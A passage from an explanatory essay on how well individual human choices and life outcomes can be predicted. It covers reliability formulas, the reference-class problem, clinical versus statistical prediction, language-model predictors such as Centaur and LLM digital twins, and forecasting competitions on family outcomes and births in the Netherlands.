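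The *Spearman–Brown formula* explains why. Suppose each act reflects a stable tendency plus influences specific to the occasion, and any two acts correlate at r. The stable part then accounts for a share r of the variation in single acts, and the rest accounts for 1 − r. Averaging k acts leaves the stable part unchanged but divides the variation from the rest by k. The stable share of the variation in the average, known as its *reliability*, is

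r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

If two single acts correlate at r = 0.15, two averages of k = 20 acts each will correlate at 3/3.85, or about 0.78.

The next table shows forecasts of various things from 20 past acts, using the same numbers and again assuming bell curves. The last column gives the chance of correctly guessing whether the person will be above or below the average for all people.

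| What the forecaster predicts | Correlation with the forecast | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| The next act | 0.34 | 61% |
| The average of the next 5 acts | 0.60 | 71% |
| The average of the next 20 acts | 0.78 | 78% |
| The average of the next 100 acts | 0.86 | 83% |

More records of a person's past acts would hardly improve the forecast of the next one. Even a forecaster who knew the person's tendency perfectly would reach a correlation of only √0.15, or 0.39, and guess correctly 63% of the time. Mischel and Epstein could therefore both be right, since Mischel was mostly concerned with particular acts and Epstein with averages.

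Mischel also objected that averaging discards useful information about situations. In 1994 he, Yuichi Shoda and Jack Wright reported observations of children at a summer camp. Some children became aggressive mainly when other children provoked them, and others mainly when adults warned them. These patterns were fairly stable, so somebody who knows both the child and the situation can predict some of the variation around the child's average aggression, all of which the formula treats as noise that cancels out.

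### Which group's average applies?

Suppose 50% of people over 60 accept the coin toss that wins $25 or loses $10, and 90% of skydivers do. Maria is 63 and skydives. Both rates may be accurate, but they give different forecasts for her. We also can't work out the rate among skydivers over 60 from these two rates, because that group may be too small to affect either one much. The logician John Venn described this difficulty in 1866, and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach later called it the *problem of the reference class*.

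The narrowest group that fits Maria may be too small to give a reliable rate. If the data contain only 12 skydivers over 60, and eight of them accepted, the estimated rate is 67% with a standard error of about 14 percentage points. The forecaster has to choose between a large group that resembles Maria in few ways and a small group whose rate is uncertain.

In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the main theories of probability don't avoid the problem of choosing a group by assuming that Maria has a probability of her own, which groups only help to estimate. Some theories define probability as a *propensity*, a tendency of a situation to produce an outcome. But someone has to specify which features define the situation, such as Maria's age, her mood or the whole state of her brain, and the propensity depends on that choice. Other theories define probability as a degree of belief.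 Those that allow any consistent belief give a forecaster no guidance, and those that require beliefs to follow known frequencies still leave the forecaster to choose a group.

Hájek's solution is to treat conditional probabilities as basic. There is a probability that Maria accepts given that she is over 60, and another given that she skydives, but no further fact about which is her real probability. This is close to Dawid's view that an individual probability is relative to a body of information. In the 2017 version of his paper, Dawid also contrasts two ways of connecting individuals with groups. A forecaster can start from group rates and apply them to individuals, or start from individual forecasts and check them against group outcomes. The second approach doesn't require a single correct group for Maria, but two forecasters with different information can both pass the checks and still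 disagree about her.

### Broken legs

One fact about a person can make the statistics for every available group irrelevant. In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. If the forecaster then learns that the professor has just broken his leg, she should ignore the formula. She doesn't need records of professors with broken legs, because she already knows how a broken leg affects people's plans.

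Formulas have matched or beaten human experts in most comparisons, even though experts can notice facts that a formula leaves out, as in the example. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the two on questions such as who would succeed in training or commit another crime, and formulas did at least as well in all but one or so. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 comparisons from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts were clearly better in 6% to 16%.

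Experts do badly partly because they see too many "broken legs", or cases exceptional enough to justify overriding the formula. For a yes-or-no forecast, overriding helps only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. Suppose a formula is right in 80 of 100 cases, and an expert reverses it in ten that look exceptional. If the formula was right in seven of those ten, she corrects three errors and introduces seven, leaving 76 correct forecasts. Cases in which the formula is only somewhat less reliable than usual are much more common than real broken legs.

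A rule can also fail because people are inconsistent. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg built formulas that imitated how individual clinicians used a personality test to diagnose patients. The formulas were generally slightly more accurate than the clinicians, because they applied each clinician's policy the same way every time.

These comparisons show only that experts usually predict individuals no better than formulas do, not that formulas predict them well. People could still look for rare facts with an obvious effect and otherwise accept the formula's forecast.

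### Models that allow for individuals

A *hierarchical model* reduces the problem of averaging over people without analyzing each person's data in isolation. It gives each person their own parameters but assumes that these come from a common distribution, which it estimates from the whole group. The less data there is about a person, the closer their estimated parameters stay to the group average.

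Suppose people accept gambles like the coin toss 70% of the time overall, and their own choice probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.15. The variance between people is 0.0225, out of a total variance of 0.21 for single choices, so two choices by the same person correlate at 0.107. With n past choices, the best weighted average gives the person's own acceptance rate a weight of

w = n × 0.107 / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.107),

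and gives the group's rate the rest. This is the Spearman–Brown formula again, because a person's record deserves more weight the more reliable it is.

With five past choices, w is 0.375. If Maria accepted one of five, her own rate is 20%, but the model forecasts 51%. If she accepted ten of 50, which is the same rate, the forecast falls to 27%. The next table gives the expected squared error for one more choice, averaged over everyone.

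| Forecast | With 5 past choices | With 50 past choices |
|---|---|---|
| The group's rate | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| The person's own rate | 0.225 | 0.191 |
| The weighted average | 0.202 | 0.191 |
| The person's true choice probability | 0.188 | 0.188 |

With five choices, a forecaster who uses only the person's own record does worse than one who ignores it. This may be one reason entrants in the 2018 competition could not beat the forecast that everyone would choose like the average person. In this example, even knowing each person's choice probability exactly would reduce the error by only about 11%.

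Tests on real choices between gambles have given mixed results. In 2015 Benjamin Scheibehenne and Thorsten Pachur compared hierarchical estimates with separate estimates for each person, using cumulative prospect theory, a rival model, and choices that the same people made on two occasions. The hierarchical estimates changed less over time and gave the later choices a higher probability. But they did no better on another measure of predictive accuracy, and the ranking of individuals on each parameter was no more stable. A change in some parameters could partly offset a change in others, which made them hard to estimate separately and may have pulled the estimates for individuals too close to the group's.

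Hierarchical models usually still assume that one formula suits everybody. Peterson, Mancoridis and Griffiths (2023), in *To each their own theory*, asked whether different people need different theories. They fitted 23 models to each of about 300 people, who had each made 300 choices between gambles, and tested the models on choices left out of the fitting. Most of the models predicted at least one person's choices best. The most successful, a version of prospect theory whose curves change with the problem, was best for almost 60 people. Prospect theory itself and theories of regret also did well.

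With so many models and such noisy choices, some models would win by luck even if everyone chose in the same way. Peterson and colleagues concede that noise may explain part of the ranking. They argue that luck should mainly decide between similar models, and the winners were quite different. This argument is not conclusive, because different theories can make similar predictions for most gambles. Still, luck alone is an unlikely explanation, because two people shared a best model about 11% of the time, compared with about 4% if all 23 models had been equally likely to win.

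In a second analysis, Peterson and colleagues first fitted each model to average choices on 10,000 other problems, then adjusted it to each person, which uses group data much as a hierarchical model does. Average errors fell or stayed about the same, and fewer models accounted for most of the wins, so some of the earlier variety probably came from having too little data on each person. A stronger test would check whether the same theory wins for the same person in a new set of choices. The study also doesn't show how much accuracy a forecaster would gain by giving each person a separate theory, because it compares the theories' average errors but doesn't include the error of that approach.

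Another approach is to give the model facts about the person besides her choices. Toyota Research Institute's *Personalized choice prediction with less user information* (2024) describes a neural network that uses survey answers about each person and the conditions of the task. The network consistently predicted choices better than linear models and other baselines. More personal information generally improved the predictions, but each extra survey took people's time and cost money. The researchers therefore also developed a way to train the network with fewer surveys.

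## Can a language model predict what a particular person will answer?

Much of what a forecaster might know about somebody comes as text, such as a record of earlier choices, a questionnaire or an interview. Large language models, which learn to predict the next word from enormous amounts of writing, can use all of it. Researchers use these models to predict individuals' choices in two ways. Some *fine-tune* a model by training it further on a smaller set of data, in this case choices from psychology experiments. Others leave the model unchanged, give it facts about one real person, and ask it to answer as that person would. They call the result a *digital twin*.

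### Ten million choices

The best-known fine-tuned model is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They transcribed by hand 160 experiments, including choices between gambles, memory tests and slot-machine games. The collection, called Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, including the instructions, what the person saw and every response.

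Binz and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion adjustable numbers. They left those numbers unchanged and added 0.15% as many new ones, which they adjusted to make the human responses more probable. Only errors on human responses counted in training, so the model learned to predict what people did rather than how experimenters phrase instructions.

They trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. If q is the probability that the model gave to the response a person actually made, the score for that response is

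−ln(q).

Lower scores are better, and like squared error, this score is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. The table's last column converts each average score back into a typical probability (the geometric mean).

| Model | Average score | Typical probability given to the actual response |
|---|---|---|
| Even guess between two options | 0.69 | 50% |
| Llama without fine-tuning | 0.58 | 56% |
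| Specialised psychological models | 0.56 | 57% |
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |

The specialised models included a version of prospect theory and several models of learning from reward. Centaur beat them in all but one experiment. It also did better than Llama on experiments outside its training data. One experiment replaced a familiar story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, another added a third slot machine to a game with two, and another used logic questions, a subject Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of training.

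### What "held-out" means

Binz and colleagues describe the test as predicting held-out participants, meaning people whose choices were not used in training. But when Centaur predicts someone's 61st play on a slot machine, its input includes her first 60 plays and what each one paid, so only its prediction of her first play uses no information about her.

The specialised models could adapt less to each new person, because Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to all the training participants and used it for everyone new. The learning models could still adjust their predictions to the rewards a person had received, but not to how cautious or erratic that person was.

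Using a person's earlier choices could greatly improve a model's predictions, even if the model doesn't explain those choices any better. Suppose half of all people press the left button 90% of the time and the other half press the right button 90% of the time. A model with one set of parameters for everybody can only forecast 50%, which scores 0.69 (lower is better). A model that uses each person's earlier presses can soon forecast 90% for the button that person favours, and its score approaches 0.33. Centaur's advantage of about 0.12 over the specialised models may therefore come partly from adapting to individuals. A fairer comparison would let the specialised models update each person's parameters as her choices came in.

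Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play some of the games by itself, with its own earlier choices, rather than a person's, as the record. In one game, it won an average of 54.1 points, close to the human average of 52.8. In another, its simulated players varied in strategy much as real players do. A model can pass these tests by producing a realistic population of players, without predicting what any particular person will do.

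### Prediction without a theory

Critics have mostly objected to Centaur as an explanation of behaviour. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that it is on a path to a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mental mechanism. No serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, but a model like Centaur could learn to reproduce data showing this if trained on them. Orr and colleagues add that Centaur works from a written version of each experiment, while many participants saw pictures or had to respond at a certain speed. Nobody has given people the written versions to check that they behave the same way.

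Binz and colleagues tested whether Centaur predicts an artificial player as well as it predicts people. In a set of economic games, it predicted 64% of human responses but only 35% of the artificial player's. This is evidence that Centaur learned something specific to people, but it doesn't answer the objection, which is about what the same method could have learned from other data.

A good fit is also weak evidence that a model works the way people do. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of the spaceship game without training them on it. These models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and in some cases the difference was not statistically significant. If quite different systems can fit the same behaviour, a good fit can't show which of them works like a human mind.

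Binz and colleagues say the next step is to turn Centaur into a theory, and they give an example of how it could help. In one experiment, people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. The researchers gave the data to a language model, DeepSeek-R1, which generated the explanation that people count positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. As a formula, this rule fitted much worse than Centaur, scoring 181.7 against 72.5 on a measure where lower is better. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not, where people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A weighted average of the two parts of the rule scored 71.7, as good as Centaur, and is easy to understand. Here the researchers fitted the formula to each person separately,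 which the main comparison did not allow.

### Altered prompts and smaller models

Another criticism is that Centaur might ignore the task and just continue patterns in a person's sequence of responses. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) describes two 2025 studies, by Xie and Zhu and by Liu and Ding, that each altered the prompts for four experiments. Centaur kept most of its accuracy when the prompt lacked the instructions or contained only the earlier choices. Someone who had never read the instructions would presumably play differently, so a model that used them properly should have done much worse without them.

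Oh and Gobet repeated the exercise on 27 experiments with eight smaller models that they had trained on the same data. They measured how much of each model's improvement over chance remained:

retention = (chance error − error with altered prompt) / (chance error − error with full prompt).

Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of the improvement. That figure fell to −12% when the researchers also replaced what people saw and won with placeholders such as "a shape" or "some points", and to −26% when the models were given only the earlier choices. On average, then, the models relied on the content of the task, and the earlier results seem to hold only for some experiments.

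The negative figures mean that the models scored below chance by making confident wrong forecasts, probably because they weren't trained on prompts altered in this way. A model that lacked information and lowered its confidence accordingly would score at chance, with a retention of zero. The test is good evidence about what information the models use, but it doesn't measure how well a model could predict from a person's earlier choices if it were trained with only those choices as input.

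To test whether Centaur needed 70 billion parameters, Oh and Gobet also trained 14 smaller models, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters. On held-out participants, fine-tuning improved the eight models they mainly compared by 0.188 on average, while increasing the size from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters within one family added only 0.019. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur if fine-tuning adjusted enough parameters.

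Models of such different sizes may score nearly the same because they are close to the noise ceiling, the best score that the information allows. Oh and Gobet propose using small models to estimate this ceiling. As they acknowledge, the similar scores could also reflect a shared limitation, since all the models learned from the same data by the same method. On 18 experiments from outside the training data, the eight models' scores ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and larger models did clearly better, with no sign of a ceiling.

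Psych-101 doesn't follow people across experiments, so it can't show whether a person's choices in one experiment help to predict their choices in another. It also contains little information about the participants. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), by Marcel Binz and colleagues, introduces a successor, Psych-201, with about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. Psych-201 adds details such as age, nationality and questionnaire answers, but Oh and Gobet note that it doesn't follow people across experiments either.

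### Agents built from interviews

Joon Sung Park and colleagues used the second method in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans about their lives for about two hours each. The researchers then gave a language model one person's transcript at a time and asked it to answer survey questions as that person. The participants answered the same questions themselves, and again two weeks later.

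On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances, the agents matched about 69% of people's answers. People matched about 81% of their own earlier answers. The widely reported figure of 85% is the ratio of the two:

68.85% / 81.25% = 85%.

This figure is the agents' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers, not the share of answers that the agents got right. It also isn't a percentage of the best possible accuracy, which can be higher than the rate at which people repeat their answers. On questions with two options, people who repeat 81% of their answers could be up to 89% predictable, and a forecaster who reached 89% accuracy would score 110% on this ratio.

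The ratio also counts matches that anybody could guess. Agents that received only demographic facts, such as age, sex and politics, scored about 14 points lower on the ratio, matching about 58% of answers. The interview raised that share to 69%, which is a real improvement but a smaller one than "85%" might suggest.

### Nineteen new studies

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used Twin-2K-500, a dataset of about 2,000 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. The researchers invited them to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 did. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing people were to share an article or apply for a job. The researchers gave the language model GPT-4.1 each person's earlier answers, followed by the new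 questions.

According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AI Tried to Make a "Digital Copy" of a Human*, the study appeared in Science Advances. The study is very probably also the "new study" in Gupta's *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (2026), which reported in Science News that digital twins don't yet replicate the views of the people they imitate.

Peng and colleagues defined accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation across people between the twins' answers and the real ones.

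| What the model received | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| The questions only | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| The questions and 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| The questions and all earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The model without any personal data achieved 88% of the twins' improvement over random answers. Its correlation is above zero because some people got different versions of a question. Adding hundreds of answers to the 14 demographic facts made no significant difference to accuracy, but it did raise the correlation.

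Accuracy and correlation can differ in this way because accuracy depends on how close each forecast is to the person's answer, while correlation depends on whether higher forecasts go with higher answers. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with the same demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A demographic model might answer 3 for both, and full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every forecast is off by one point, but only the twins' forecasts put the two people in the right order.

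Other versions of the method did little better. The researchers tried several newer language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the highest correlation from any version was 0.23. Twins built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT.

### How both results can be true

The same twins can score high on accuracy even when their answers correlate only weakly with people's actual answers. When Olivier Toubia and colleagues first published Twin-2K-500, they reported that its twins were 72% accurate, which was 88% of people's agreement with their own earlier answers. In the new studies, the twins were slightly more accurate, at 75%, but the average correlation was only 0.20.

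Park's team did report much higher correlations, but they calculated them across questions for each person, while Peng's team calculated them across people for each question. Suppose that the average answers to a set of questions have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, because nearly everybody agrees with some statements and rejects others. Around each average, people's answers have a standard deviation of 1 point. A model that gives the average answer every time, whoever it is imitating, will have a correlation across questions of about

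1.5 / √(1.5² + 1²) = 0.83

for a typical person. Across people its correlation is zero, because all its twins give the same answer. The first figure mostly reflects knowledge of the questions. Anyone who wants to know which of two customers will buy a product needs the second.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested twins built with six language models on 17 tasks from Twin-2K-500. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%. For the same twins, correlations across questions were medium to large, but correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than random answers would give.

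The questions also differed. Park's team tested their agents on well-known surveys and experiments, which may have been in the language model's training data. An interview about somebody's life may also contain the answers to some survey questions, and Peng and colleagues point out that outsiders can't check how often this happened because the transcripts are not public. Their own studies included many new questions, often on topics the person's earlier answers barely covered. In line with this, Zhang and Ma found that twins predicted answers to a personality test best when their input included closely related traits. The twins did nearly as well with those traits alone as with everything known about the person. Two hours of conversation may also reveal more about a person than 500 survey answers do, but no test has yet compared the two on the same people and questions.

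A correlation of 0.20 is also better than it looks, because a perfect score was never possible. If people's answers to the same question on two occasions correlate at 0.6, even a forecaster who knew everyone's usual answer could reach only √0.6, or 0.77. The earlier answers may also contain little information about the new ones. To check this, Peng and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning model for each outcome on the same personal data and the actual answers of up to 650 other participants. Its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins, which had no answers to the new questions to learn from, did as well as this model when it was trained on about 180 people's answers. So the language model extracted a good part of what the conventional method could find, and better predictions will probably require different facts about the person.

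### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the twins' answers differed systematically from people's:

- *Too little individuality.* Twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of the model without personal data than to those of the people they imitated.
- *Stereotyping.* They were closer still to the answers of a model that had only the demographic facts.
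- *Uneven accuracy.* Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.
- *Ideological bias.* Twins were more trusting of other people than their originals were, and also more favourable to technology, for example to algorithms that select job applicants.
- *Too much rationality.* Twins knew facts that people didn't, and failed to show the attraction and compromise effects, in which adding an option changes how people choose between the others.

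A model's guesses can vary less than people's real answers and still be good predictions. When a forecaster's information supports a correlation of only 0.20, the guesses with the lowest squared error vary a fifth as much as the real answers. A good forecaster of individuals should therefore give cautious, similar guesses. This similarity becomes a fault when somebody treats the guesses as a simulated population, because the population will then look far more uniform than it is.

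Excessive rationality is a fault for either purpose. Three of the six models that Zhang and Ma tested gave the correct number of African countries more than 90% of the time, whereas people's guesses drift towards whatever number they have just seen. When asked about a risky vaccine, about 45% of people typically refuse it, but only between 0.2% and 9.4% of the digital twins did. One possible cause is *post-training*, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into the kind of helpful assistant that most digital twins run on. In a 2026 paper, Binz and colleagues found that post-training makes many kinds of models less like people.

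Twins can also look more human than they are. One of the mega-study's experiments was a famous test of the *default effect*, a tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected. Twins showed a strong effect in that experiment but none in a new experiment on the same effect. They probably showed it in the famous experiment because the language model's training data included the result.

### Groups of twins

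Averaging twins' answers to predict a group cancels errors that go in different directions, but many of the twins' errors go in the same direction, so adding more twins wouldn't help. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' average answer missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, about as far as the average of eight randomly chosen people typically would.

Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) reports similar trouble with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Across nearly 300 questions, the twins' results differed from those of real surveys by 12 percentage points on average. The twins' answers implied that 97% of Hispanic adults were likely to follow the World Cup, when the real figure was 43%. And 98% of the twins correctly identified which right the First Amendment guarantees, compared with 52% of Americans. Nearly half of the questions had at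 least one answer that no twin picked. In a smaller comparison, GPT-5.1's answers made the public look more extreme than it is, while Claude's made it look more moderate.

*Decision models*, a new class of AI models, may be better suited to this. They return a probability for each of a fixed set of options instead of writing text. In *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026) compared ten of them with eight language models on a survey of household spending, several economic games and a field experiment on the labour market. The decision models that do best on general benchmarks reproduced the variation in human responses more closely than the language models did in all three settings. They matched the most common response as well as the language models did in the spending survey, but less well in the games. They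 were also about ten times faster than the fastest language model.

This comparison, published in November 2026, concerns groups. Variation and the most common response describe a whole set of answers, so a model can predict both correctly without matching each answer to the person who gave it.

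## How predictable are choices and lives outside the laboratory?

In the laboratory, a choice between two gambles takes a few seconds, and the forecaster knows exactly what the options are. Outside it, forecasters often want to know what will happen to somebody over months or years, which depends on the person's choices, other people's choices and luck. But the forecaster may have thousands of facts about the person instead of a few earlier answers.

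### Six outcomes in 4,242 families

The Fragile Families study follows thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Interviewers questioned the parents, teachers and eventually the children, and also tested the children at home. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition based on this study. The organizers gave researchers 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. They also revealed six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families, and 160 teams predicted the same outcomes for the rest.

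The outcomes were the child's school grades, the child's "grit" (perseverance), the family's material hardship, whether the family suffered an eviction, whether the main caregiver lost a job, and whether the caregiver took part in job training. The score was

R² = 1 − (squared error of the forecasts) / (squared error of always forecasting the average).

A forecaster who predicts the average for everybody scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The best entries scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means that the typical error was only 11% smaller than it would be from predicting the average for everybody, and a score of 0.05 means it was 2.5% smaller.

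The same forecasts would have looked much better if scored on accuracy. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, only 6% of families in the training data had been evicted, so a forecaster who predicted no evictions would be correct about 94% of the time.

Salganik and colleagues also tested a simple model with four variables. Three described the mother at the child's birth (her race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was an earlier measurement of the outcome or something close to it. The best entries predicted only slightly better than this model, and many entries did worse. The teams used very different methods but made similar forecasts, which were closer to each other than to the truth. Averaging the forecasts therefore improved accuracy only a little, unlike averaging models of risky choice.

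Taking part in job training is the only one of the six outcomes that is plainly the person's own choice, and it was among the hardest to predict. Landlords decide on evictions, and employers decide on layoffs. Sara McLanahan, who ran the underlying study, told Princeton SPIA (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories leave out important variables.

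### What the forecasts missed

To find out why the forecasts of grades failed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They mostly picked children whose grades were far above or below the best model's forecast. The person leading each interview didn't know the grades or the forecast.

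The interviews suggested three sources of irreducible error, the part that no method could remove without different information:

- *Later events.* A girl called Bella had a stable childhood, but then her father died, her mother became depressed, and her grades fell. Charles, who attended school online, spent one term in the basement playing video games. The model predicted an average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but he reported 1.75.
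- *Facts that nobody recorded.* Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning, and her grandparents helped her get into a better one. Her average was 3.75, compared with a forecast of 3.04.
- *Crude measurement.* Hennessey said at age nine that she was "not very close" to her mother, which was the lowest answer available. Their relationship was in fact violent, and her average was 1.25 instead of the predicted 2.71.

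These explanations are plausible, but people can usually find a reason for an outcome they already know. Some other children who lose a parent or play video games in the basement keep getting good grades. The interviews therefore show what kinds of facts a forecast can miss, but not how much knowing those facts would have improved the forecasts.

Learning error, the error from estimating group averages badly, was probably large as well. Even if an expert cut the 12,942 variables to 1,000, a model with an effect for each variable and an interaction for each pair would have 500,500 numbers to estimate from only 2,121 children with known grades. More facts about each child might reduce the irreducible error, but they would give the model even more numbers to estimate.

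### Who will have a child?

A recent competition, Predicting Fertility in the Netherlands (PreFer), used data on far more people. Researchers used data up to 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child between 2021 and 2023. Having a child is closer to a choice than most life outcomes are, since only an estimated 17% of Dutch births are unplanned.

*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a two-part competition. In one part, 147 researchers used a long-running survey in which 1,382 people had known outcomes. In the other, 12 teams used government registers covering the income, jobs, addresses, relatives, neighbours and colleagues of about six million people.

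The main score was F1, which combines *precision* (the share of predicted parents who did have a child) and *recall* (the share of actual new parents whom the model identified):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Forecast | Precision | Recall | F1 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, basic demographic facts | 39% | 18% | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Survey, stated intentions only | 76% | 55% | 0.64 | 0.38 |
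| Survey, best model | 91% | 66% | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Registers, basic demographic facts | 49% | 12% | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Registers, best model | 55% | 64% | 0.59 | 0.35 |

The best models had a much higher R² than any entry in the Fragile Families Challenge, but they still failed to identify about a third of the people who had a child.

The survey and register scores can't be compared directly, because 22% of the survey sample had a child, compared with 15% of people in the registers. After Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, the best survey model's F1 fell to 0.63, still no worse than the register model's 0.59. For the same people, the survey model also had a lower squared error, 0.09 compared with 0.12. Adding the register model's forecasts to a version of the survey model raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68.

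The register model hardly improved when trained on more than about 100,000 people, although four million were available, so having too few cases was not the main problem. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of new parents, and combining models didn't help. Most of the remaining error therefore seems to come from missing information or chance.

Some of the chance is biological. To estimate how much, Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which everybody who had a partner and wanted a child within three years started trying immediately, and nobody changed their mind. Only conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure were random. A forecaster who knew everybody's age, partnership and intentions would have an F1 between 0.86 and 0.94 for the survey, depending on how many births result from contraceptive failure.

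The best model's 0.76 is well below that range. The simulation leaves out the ways couples wait, separate or change their minds, so the true ceiling for a forecaster with data from 2020 could be much lower. The ceiling could also rise with new kinds of data, as Yan and Rahal would point out, because health or genetic records might predict some of what the simulation treats as chance.

Some of the successful forecasts also concerned pregnancies that had already begun, so they did not predict a decision. Most babies born before October 2021 were conceived by the end of 2020, when the data ended, and the survey asked whether people or their partners were already pregnant. In the register data, recall was highest for births at the start of the period and fell most steeply over the first few months.

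### Life histories as text

Another approach treats a life as a sequence of events and analyses it much as a language model analyses a sequence of words. The best-known example is life2vec, which Germans Savcisens and colleagues trained on Danish registers and described in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023). It predicted death and "personality nuances" (answers to individual questions in a personality test) better than other methods trained on the same data. Neither target is much like a decision, because people don't usually choose to die, and a questionnaire answer describes a person without committing them to anything.

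PreFer is a better test of whether the approach can predict decisions. One team trained a similar model on Dutch life histories, and another fine-tuned a language model on histories written out as text. Both had an F1 of 0.57, slightly below the winning model, a conventional collection of decision trees that had an F1 of 0.59. *LifeSentence* (2026) reports that a language model trained on panel data from about 65,000 people beat traditional models across 18 tasks. But a model can outperform others and still be wrong about many individuals, as the PreFer winner was.

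### Do people do what they intend?

The survey's main advantage over the registers was that it asked people about their plans. When Sivak and colleagues removed the answers about plans from the best survey model, its F1 score fell from 0.76 to 0.65. Only 38% of the survey models beat a forecast based on stated intentions alone.

In 2002 Paschal Sheeran combined ten earlier meta-analyses, covering 422 studies, and found an average correlation of 0.53 between what people intended and what they later did. That is much higher than the 0.30 that Mischel gave as the usual limit for predicting behavior from personality traits.

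When people's intentions fail to predict their behaviour, it is usually because they intended to act and didn't. In studies Sheeran reviewed of health behaviours such as exercise and cancer screening, about 47% of people who intended to act failed to, while only about 7% of those who did not intend to act did so anyway. Intentions not to act are better predictors because doing nothing takes no effort and needs no opportunity.

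The Dutch survey shows a similar asymmetry. About 66% of people who hoped for a child within three years had one. Calculating from the published precision and recall, we find that about 12% of the others, including people who were unsure or hadn't answered the question, also had one. People who hoped for a child within one or two years were more likely to have one than those who said three years.

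Intentions may also predict actions better than they cause them. In 2006 Thomas Webb and Sheeran reviewed 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. On average, intentions shifted by 0.66 standard deviations, but behaviour shifted by only 0.36. A person who already exercises will probably say she intends to continue, so her answer partly reflects an existing habit. Her answer therefore helps predict whether she will exercise, but persuading somebody else to give the same answer may not make them exercise.

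### Where will somebody be in an hour?

Lives are generally hard to predict, but Lundberg and colleagues expected exceptions for outcomes that closely follow their own past values and for forecasts over very short periods, such as a day. A person's location over the next hour fits both descriptions.

*Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2010) estimated that forecasts of a person's hourly location could be right up to 93% of the time. The researchers started with three months of records from 50,000 active mobile phone users and later dropped the 5,000 users whose records had the most gaps. Each call showed the nearest phone tower. They divided time into hours and treated the area around each tower, about 3 km² on average, as one place.

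They first measured the *entropy* of each person's record, which is the uncertainty about her next location, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and S bits are equivalent to choosing at random among 2^S places. Their measure accounted for the order of visits as well as how often she went to each place. A typical person's entropy was 0.8 bits, equivalent to about 1.7 places, though she visited dozens. The researchers had to extrapolate from incomplete records because a typical person made no call in about 70% of hours.

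They then used *Fano's inequality* to convert entropy into a limit on accuracy. Suppose that a person visits N places and a forecaster is right with probability Π. The uncertainty about her location has two parts: whether the forecast is right and, if it is wrong, which of the other N − 1 places she is in. The second part is largest when all of those places are equally likely, so

S ≤ H(Π) + (1 − Π)·log₂(N − 1),

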